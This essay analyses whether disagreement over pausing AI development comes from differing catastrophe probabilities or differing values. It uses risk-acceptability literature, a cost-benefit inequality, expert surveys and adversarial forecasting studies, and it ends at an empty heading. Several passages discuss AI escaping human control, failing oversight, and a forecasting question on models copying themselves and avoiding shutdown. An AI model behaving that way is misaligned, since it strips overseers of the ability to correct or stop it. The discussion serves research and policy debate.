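# Probability or values: what people disagree about when they disagree about pausing AI

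## What do people disagree about when they disagree about slowing AI?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying the most capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The idea became widely known in 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. People who support a pause mostly fear that systems more capable than humans could escape human control and cause a disaster as large as human extinction. Some opponents think such a disaster is very unlikely. Others think the medical and economic gains from AI are too large to delay. Still others take the danger seriously but doubt that a halt would reduce it.

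Two people arguing over "a pause" may well have different proposals in mind. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. A conditional pause ends when a condition is met, such as a developer demonstrating that it can control its next model. An indefinite pause has no specified end. Any of these could apply to a single company that stops voluntarily, every company under one government, or, by treaty, companies in several countries. The form of the pause changes the argument because a company that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue, while the parties to a treaty need a way to check who complies.

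Much of the debate is about *p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. People don't agree on which catastrophe the term covers, or by when it would have to happen. Some mean the death of everyone within this century, while others mean any *existential catastrophe*, which also includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects short of extinction. The numbers people give range from far below 1% to above 90%, but this spread may not explain the whole disagreement about slowing AI.

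In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, posted in June 2024, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, objected to that picture. The contributor put the risk of AI ruin at 70% but complained that too much of the discussion was about the size of the figure. If the risk were only 5%, and there were a robust argument that a five-year pause would lower it to 4%, the contributor argued, pausing would clearly be better, even after counting the people who would die preventable deaths during the wait. An opponent could dispute the 5% or the claim that a five-year pause would lower it by a percentage point. An opponent could also agree with the whole forecast and still think that a one-point reduction doesn't justify delaying cures by five years.

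### Measuring a risk and judging it acceptable

The distinction between how large a risk is and whether it is worth running comes from risk studies, where researchers developed it during disputes over nuclear power and industrial chemicals. Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969) was an early attempt to measure acceptability. Starr reasoned that society had arrived at acceptable balances of risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident statistics should reveal them. His most famous result was that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the risk people will accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

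Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different curves. Starr had compared miners' accident rates with their whole wage. Otway and Cohen subtracted the two dollars an hour that a miner would earn for the basic work, and Starr's cubic relationship became nearly linear. Voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8. Involuntary ones fitted roughly a sixth power, but on only three points, after they dropped one that Starr had placed arbitrarily. Valuing electricity differently cut its yearly benefit from about $1,000 per person to about $100. They agreed that choice and personal control affect what people accept, but they thought any particular ratio speculative. Their more basic objection was that accident records show how large past risks were but not how people perceived those risks, or the benefits, at the time, so a count of deaths is not enough to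 judge whether a risk is acceptable.

Harold Davis's editorial *Public safety* (*Physics Today*, September 1976) summarised William Lowrance's argument in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. A product or course of action is safe if its risks are acceptable, and the public or its representatives have to decide whether they are.

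A committee of the US National Research Council then included a version of this division in its advice to federal regulators. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983) defines risk assessment as characterising the potential harm to health, including which effects occur, in how many people, at what exposures, and with what uncertainty. Risk management is the choice among regulatory options, which "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" on such matters as the acceptability of risk and the reasonableness of the costs of control. D. Warner North, a committee member, later stressed in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee had asked for a conceptual distinction, not separation. The committee had written that assessment and management interact in practice, and that communication should go in both directions.

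For AI, the corresponding terms are *risk magnitude* and *risk acceptability*. Risk magnitude is how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. Risk acceptability is whether a risk of that size is worth taking, given the benefits, who bears the risk and who agreed to it.

"Acceptable risk" is a slightly misleading phrase. In *Acceptable Risk*, Baruch Fischhoff (1994) observed that people choose among courses of action and take the risks that come with them, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may take on extra danger by passing a slow car to save time, yet put off the trip home until well after the bars close because waiting is little trouble. Neither choice reveals a level of risk that the driver finds acceptable in general. Fischhoff thought it might be best to drop the expression "acceptable level of risk".

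He had support from the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff had surveyed the health risks Americans face and the standards institutions apply, and had found no single level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. The agency's considerations included how severe and reversible the harm is, whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they are compensated, the benefits of the activity, and the risks and benefits of any alternatives. Several of these count against accepting a risk of human extinction, which is irreversible and which most of the people exposed would never have agreed to risk. So a person who drives to work every day but refuses a smaller chance of death from AI is not obviously inconsistent.

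### A rule for weighing a pause

A simple inequality puts the quantities together. A pause of *T* years is favoured when

**e × p × L > T × B + C**

Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, and *e* is the pause's effectiveness, the share of that probability it removes, net of any risk it adds. *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, *B* is the benefit forgone in each year of waiting, and *C* is the pause's other downsides. The left side is the loss the pause can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the pause's total downside.

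If we measure everything in years of forgone benefit, *B* is 1. A loss of 100 then means the catastrophe would be as bad as going without AI's yearly benefit for a century. For a five-year pause with no other downsides, the right side is 5.

| Case | e | p | L | e × p × L | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 20% | 100 | 6 | Pause |
| Lower probability | 0.3 | 2% | 100 | 0.6 | Go ahead |
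| Lower probability, larger loss | 0.3 | 2% | 1,000 | 6 | Pause |
| Starting values, weaker pause | 0.2 | 20% | 100 | 4 | Go ahead |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Two people will reach the same conclusion if one thinks catastrophe is ten times less likely than the other does, but also ten times worse. People who agree on both the probability and the stakes can still reach opposite conclusions because they differ modestly about what a pause would achieve.

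Rearranging the inequality gives a *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still better than pausing. It equals (T × B + C) divided by (e × L). With the starting values, the cutoff is about 17%. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, it drops to 1.7%, so two people who both put the risk at 10% but assign these different losses would disagree about the pause, and comparing forecasts would not settle it. If the loss stays at 100 and the pause removes only a fifth of the risk, the cutoff rises to 25%. If the pause removes none of the risk, there is no cutoff, because no probability of catastrophe would be high enough to justify it. The algebra expresses Fischhoff's observation that how much risk a person should accept depends on the alternatives. For anyone who thinks a pause would add risk on balance, *e* is negative, and a higher p(doom) may then count against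 pausing.

The same rule applies to the forum contributor's example. Lowering the risk from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of it, so *e* × *p* is 0.01. A five-year pause with no other drawbacks is then worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 500 years of benefit. Many people would say that extinction is far worse than that, and they will find the case as clear as the contributor did. Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive, and who expects AI to lengthen their lives a great deal, might disagree. The step from "it lowers the risk" to "it is worth doing" relied on an unstated judgment about *L*.

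Different forms of pause change different terms. If one company stops alone, *e* is probably small because its rivals keep going, and it could be negative if that company was the most careful. A treaty might raise *e* and would very likely raise *C*. With an indefinite pause, the right side keeps growing with *T* while the left side can never exceed *p* × *L*, so a supporter needs either an enormous *L* or some reason to expect the pause to end. In practice, *e* also depends on *T*, because a one-month pause gives researchers little time to make anything safer.

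*C* is the easiest term to overlook. The contributor mentioned two things it might include. Development might be politically hard to restart after safety research had succeeded, and a less friendly country might use the pause to get closer to building such systems. The contributor answered that critics should judge the best pause advocates could realistically get, not one designed without regard for side effects. Another participant in the thread argued that campaigning too early could discredit the idea of pausing. If large campaigns tried and failed to block three big models in a row on grounds of extinction risk, and nothing terrible happened after each release, pausing would be a laughing stock by the time a dangerous system arrived. This participant would not have backed a pause movement in 2024 even at a 5% risk, and wanted to wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger.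 The contributor agreed that timing was an important part of the discussion. So a person can oppose today's campaign while accepting the probability, the stakes and the usefulness of a pause at the right moment.

The inequality also ignores who gains and who loses, because it adds up gains and losses over everybody. Fischhoff rejected that way of judging technologies. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. He proposed that a technology has an acceptable level of risk only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He gave the example of a chemical plant that exposes two neighbours to the same emissions. One is a middle-aged employee who chose to live by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when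 the plant arrived. A single total does not show the difference between them. Two people could agree on every number in the inequality and still disagree about whether to judge a technology by the total, which is also a disagreement about acceptability.

### Swapping one number at a time

The possible sources of disagreement are probability (*p*), acceptability (mainly the size of *L* relative to *B*, but also who bears the risk and who consented) and pause effectiveness (*e*). The *substitution test* shows which of them matters in a particular dispute. We replace one party's value for a single quantity with the other party's, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict on the pause changes. For example, an opponent of the pause who holds the values in the second row of the table has a probability of 2% and a total of 0.6. If we replace her probability with the 20% from the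 first row, her total becomes 6 and she favours the pause. Probability is therefore a *crux* for her, meaning a question whose answer would change her conclusion.

A large disagreement about p(doom) need not be a crux. Suppose two people both set the loss at 100,000, because they care about a very long future, and both set *e* at 0.3. One thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and gets 300, while the other thinks it is 99% and gets 29,700. Both totals are far above 5, so the disagreement doesn't affect how they vote on this pause, though it might matter a great deal for other decisions.

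The test is harder to interpret when people differ on several quantities at once. Suppose a supporter of a pause puts the probability at 20% and the loss at 1,000, for a total of 60, while an opponent puts them at 2% and 100, for a total of 0.6. They agree that *e* is 0.3 and that the downside of pausing is 5. If the opponent adopted just one of the supporter's figures, whether the probability or the loss, her total would rise to 6 and she would favour the pause. An observer who swapped only the probability would conclude that the two disagree about probability, and one who swapped only the loss would conclude that they disagree about values. If the supporter instead adopted just one of the opponent's figures, his total would fall to 6 and he would still favour the pause, so neither quantity would look decisive.

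Adding further downsides of 5 brings the pause's total downside to 10 and reverses these results. A total of 6 is no longer enough to justify the pause. The opponent now has to accept both of the supporter's numbers before she changes her mind, while the supporter stops favoring the pause if he accepts either of hers.

Attempts to say how much of the disagreement is due to each quantity run into the same difficulty. The gap between the two totals is 59.4. If we start from the opponent's figures and change the probability first, that step adds 5.4 and changing the loss afterwards adds 54, so probability appears to account for 9% of the gap. If we change the loss first, probability appears to account for 91%. The order matters because the quantities are multiplied, so the effect of changing one depends on the current value of the other. Averaging over the two orders and comparing ratios instead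 of differences both give an even split here, but these are conventions that someone has to choose. A claim that the pause dispute is, say, 70% about probability means little until the person making it specifies the convention, the parties and the particular pause.

### Judgment inside the estimate

*L* is partly factual, since it depends on how many people would die, and partly a matter of how much weight to give their deaths and the lives of people who might have come after them. So far the probability has stood for a plain estimate, with values entering only through *L* and *B*, but it may involve values too. The 1983 committee had already run into this problem with chemicals that cause cancer.

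Regulators of such chemicals often care about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The largest animal study on record at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. To estimate smaller risks, assessors had to extend a curve beyond the data. The National Academies committee showed five mathematical models that might fit the same mouse experiment equally well but diverged sharply at low doses. There were biological reasons to discard one, but assessors could not use the experiment to choose among the rest. The committee called such choices "inference options" and referred to the "policy judgments embodied in risk assessments". North explained the worry that, without a stated policy, these choices are left to the discretion of individual assessors or the influence of managers who want to regulate, or not to, for reasons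 unrelated to science.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to fit a curve to, which probably leaves them more room for judgment than the toxicologists had. Philosophers of science use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be. Someone who dreads false reassurance might therefore settle on a higher p(doom) than someone with the same evidence who dreads a false alarm. If so, an observer who swaps their probabilities in a substitution test also swaps some of their values, and will record the result as a disagreement about facts.

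## How far apart are the probability estimates, and do they measure the same event?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to more than 50%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about the future, and some arises because people are answering different questions. The only way to find out how much is due to the questions is to look at their wording.

### Surveys, panels and individuals

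The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question was how likely they thought advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that later put an adapted question to an audience at Harvard.

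AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, so the newest data in the series are almost two years old. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio on the findings, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at six leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

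The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for the 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, with answers as high as 100%. These quartiles let us estimate the top quarter's average. If the lower three quarters all gave the highest answers possible (1%, 10% and 25%), they would contribute 9 points to the mean, and the top quarter would have to average about 37% to bring it up to 18.3%. If they all gave the lowest answers possible (0%, 1% and 10%), the top quarter would have to average about 62%. The top quarter therefore supplies at least half of the mean.

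The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it can move a lot when only some answers change. Between the two surveys it doubled, while the mean rose by only two points. That could happen if many people answer in round numbers and a modest number switched from 5% to 10%.

Critics have objected to the question itself, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that its framing inflates the danger. In AI Impacts' 2023 results, quoted by IFLScience, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance above 10%, depending on the wording. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. Changing the wording therefore moved the share by about ten points, but at least a large minority gave double-digit figures under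 every wording AI Impacts tried.

Professional forecasters tend to give lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, between experts on existential risk and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

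Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the 2026 round that asked about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. According to a Bloomberg column that Insider.gr published in Greek, the median expert said 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, hardly changed since 2022. The Institute recruited the two expert groups separately, and the earlier one came from the field of existential risk, so the drop in the experts' median from 12% to 5% doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

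People who work on AI safety often give much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called his own number absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of filmed interviews. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people are not a representative sample. The interviewers say they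 approached people through their own contacts and that mostly those with something to say agreed.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | None stated | Median 2.1% |
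| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2100 | None stated | Median 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None stated | Above 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

### Outcome, period and condition

Only the two forecasting rows describe roughly the same event. We have to check which outcomes each person was counting before treating any other pair as a disagreement.

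Estimates can differ enormously depending on which outcome they cover. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged that 18 of these risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if business went on as usual. The other panel's estimate for the same year was 0.3%, but both groups could be right because they defined the outcome differently. "Catastrophic" here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the other panel's estimate was for the death of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Estimates can also differ widely between mass death and extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at about 9% and the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%, according to Ezra Karger,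 one of the organisers, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

Some feared outcomes need not involve deaths. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Someone who expects AI systems to take over government and industry permanently but leave people alive and comfortable could give a high probability to AI Impacts, which asks about disempowerment, and a very low one to the Forecasting Research Institute, which counts deaths. Whether to call that outcome a "catastrophe" is partly a question of values.

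Estimates can also conflict more sharply because they measure different outcomes. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares a 25% chance of extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with a 2% chance, from the Institute's experts, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Extinction would be such a catastrophe, so anyone who gives extinction 25% has to give the catastrophe at least 25%, and the difference in definitions can't explain the gap. But "extinction" is the Institute's paraphrase, and the argument fails if Amodei meant things going very badly in some broader sense.

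The period an estimate covers can easily change when it is retold. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above it says "this decade", which has only about four years left. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four, and about 54% by 2100. If nearly all the danger falls in the few years when such systems first appear, the total risk might never rise much above 10%. So converting Hubinger's number into a figure for 2100 requires knowing how he thinks the risk is spread over time.

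Survey respondents may not think hard about the time period. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked a version of its question with a 100-year limit, and IFLScience reports the same 5% for it, though the article calls these medians "means". Perhaps researchers believe that almost all the risk falls within a century, or perhaps they had one number in mind and gave it regardless of which version they saw.

The condition is the easiest of the three to miss, and for a debate about pausing it matters most. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will halt the most advanced AI for the rest of the century. If they don't, she sees a 50% chance that somebody builds AI capable of overpowering humanity by 2100. If somebody builds it, she sees a 20% chance that it causes extinction, and she sees no danger otherwise. Her beliefs give three different answers:

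- given that someone builds such AI: 20%
- given that governments do not halt it: 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%
- with no condition: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%

Maria might say 20% in an interview about superintelligence and 5% on a forecasting panel without changing her mind. In the rule for weighing a pause, *p* is the probability of catastrophe without one, so the number she needs is 10%. If she used 5%, she would be arguing against a pause partly because she expects one. A commenter on Hanania's post suspected that this happens in practice, reasoning that some optimistic forecasters must be assuming that governments will ban or curb the technology.

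The conditions stated in a question seem to change people's estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute told its experts and superforecasters to assume rapid AI progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled, according to Insider.gr. The Harvard audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. This may be because the audience's version of the question added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, or because people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried to begin with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists both explanations but cannot separate them.

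### Building an estimate from survival stories

Most of these people reported a number without showing how they reached it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a method. The three philosophers begin with a two-step argument for doom, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity. Then they ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways:

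- **Technical plateau.** Building AI powerful enough to threaten humanity proves too hard.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

They see problems with each. Recent progress and investment are evidence against a lasting technical barrier. A ban requires agreement among countries and companies that would each gain by continuing. AI's goals could come into conflict with ours through competition for resources or through our efforts to control it. Oversight has to keep working as systems become more powerful, and the risk from even brief periods of inadequate safeguards adds up over a long enough time.

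Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is a product:

**P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)**

Each factor is conditional on the earlier failures, so the layers don't have to be independent. But the person filling in the numbers has to imagine a world where those failures have happened. If there has been no ban because companies were racing one another, alignment is probably harder than it would be in general, and someone who enters her general estimate for alignment will get too low a total.

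Cappelen and colleagues run the calculation for several imaginary characters. The last column below is an addition, which leaves out the ban.

| Character | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom) without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
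| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The pessimist considers each layer nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so over four layers their probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. The paper describes this as the ratio of their chances of survival, but those differ only about threefold. A "hesitant pessimist", who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, gets a probability of doom between 32% and 81%. The paper puts the lower end at 24%, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

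The method does not narrow the range much, but it shows people where they differ. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan are about 26 points apart, and they can now argue about whether a ban would hold or whether AI goals can be made safe. A permanent ban is a form of pause, so these totals, like Maria's 5%, already include some chance of a pause. The last column is therefore a better starting point for anyone weighing one.

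Cappelen and colleagues think the exercise supports a probability of at least 5%. Someone who believes that the two plateaus together offer at most an 80% chance of survival must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to get below 5%. But these figures depend on the list of stories. A fifth way to survive, also at 50%, would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues admit that there may be other stories but see no reason to think they would vindicate the strong optimist. Their total isn't comparable with the survey figures, because it covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as doom, but not AI systems merely holding political power.

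### Are the numbers worth anything?

A calculation like this is only as reliable as the percentages put into it, and nobody has a tested way of choosing them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this their main objection in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, readers would ask for the evidence. People are used to probabilities that come from a grounded method, so they give a number more credit than a vague worry, even when the number is a guess.

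They object specifically to estimates of existential risk from AI, because the figures aren't based on a validated model. They aren't against forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, partly agrees. Harford reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Forecasters ordinarily earn trust by setting a deadline and waiting to see whether they were right, but Harford points out that this is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

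The Institute's newer project, in which language models forecast AI disasters of many sizes, partly avoids this problem, because we can observe losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds and score the forecasts against them. A good record on small disasters still may not carry over to extinction. Agreement between forecasters also doesn't help much if they share their sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The 10% in its title matches the researchers' latest median, but the models' training data presumably included the surveys.

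The usual reply is that a government can't avoid having an estimate. It will either pause AI development or let it continue. If it lets development continue, it acts as if the probability were below its risk cutoff (about 17% with the starting values used earlier), even if its officials refuse to name a number. No validated model supports that assumption either.

This reply is right, but the official's decision shows only which side of the cutoff she is on, and only if she weighs the other quantities as the rule does. She may not be weighing them at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that the reply doesn't address. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so someone who wants to restrict AI owes the public an explanation that someone who leaves it alone does not. A supporter of a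 pause could answer that companies are exposing the public to a danger it never agreed to, and that the companies owe the explanation. A better forecast wouldn't settle this dispute about who bears the burden of proof.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the stakes a person assigns. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of researchers' estimates ranged from 1% to 25%. With a cutoff of 17%, some estimates in that range favor a five-year pause and others don't, so their poor quality is a serious problem. Someone who sets the loss at 100,000 years of AI's benefits would pause at either end of the range, because both are far above her cutoff, as long as she believed the pause would reduce the risk enough. At a probability of 1%, it would have to remove at least half a percent of that risk, and nobody has a validated model for estimating the reduction either.

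## When opponents' reasoning is examined, do they part over forecasts or values?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people to argue about AI risk in order to find out why their estimates differed. In an earlier tournament, its experts and superforecasters had mostly failed to persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the exercise an *adversarial collaboration*, meaning that opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The team's journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

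### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. This meant that humanity would either die out or spend at least a million years with a population below a million or an economy below $1 trillion a year.

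Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Much of that five-point drop had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt now looked more likely. Like Maria's 5%, the 30% estimate already allows for a possible pause.

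### Why they stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One, which some critics of the tournament suspected, was that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. This is harder to believe after 80 hours of reading and discussion, and in a closing survey each side could list most of the other's best points. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned group stressed that nobody knows how to align very capable systems and that competition makes developers careless.

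A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's list left out its first point, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission is significant because each side thought it was the other's outcome that required a long run of events to go a particular way.

A second possibility was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. A useful crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and also noticeably change the estimated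 risk of catastrophe, since an event that almost certainly won't happen is unlikely to settle an argument.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The report examines the answers of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

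| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers reach this conclusion | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now. The question brings them together on average only because both think "no" is more likely, and a "no" would reassure Yael. Weighting each answer by its probability, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points. A plain weighted average gives 21.7, probably because they score disagreement on a logarithmic scale. The median sceptic would react to a "yes" more strongly than Blake, raising her estimate tenfold from 0.1% to 1%, but she saw only a 1% chance of that answer.

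The other 95% of the gap is also a difference in forecasts, not values, because everyone was forecasting the same event. The 5% figure is small partly because of arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so somebody at 0.1% cannot consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. The study also scored its questions one at a time, so it doesn't show how far several surprises together would move people.

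The METR question stays open until 31 December 2030 unless testers report such abilities sooner. Most of the expected agreement depends on a "no", which can only come at the deadline. There is already some evidence on another crux, the one that mattered most to the sceptics, which was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 5% or more. In the Institute's 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median was 2.4% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, a broader outcome that includes extinction. Their figure for extinction would therefore have to at least double in four years to reach 5%. The panel may not contain the same people as the tournament, though.

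The concerned group's best question was also about whether people like themselves would change their minds. If, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's wouldn't change. Some of the dispute is therefore about whose judgment to trust. One sceptic explained that a change in these researchers' views was no reason to change his or her own, because they seemed to think very differently.

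### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about longer periods and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

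The rows are separate medians, so they needn't add up. They suggest that many sceptics expect AI to do serious harm, but much later and perhaps in a form that humanity survives. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that robotics would lag behind and that people would still be needed for a long tail of important tasks. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, whether because of cost or by choice, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

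A sceptic who expects the danger from AI to arrive in 2300 has little reason to pause AI development now, however much she cares about her descendants, unless research done during the pause would still help them centuries later.

The last of the four explanations was that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the announcement objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons that way about other subjects too; if it does so only about AI, it may be special pleading. Another reader thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record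 favours continuity. On either reading, the groups differ over what counts as good evidence, not directly over how bad extinction would be or what would justify risking it.

### What the sceptics thought of their own numbers

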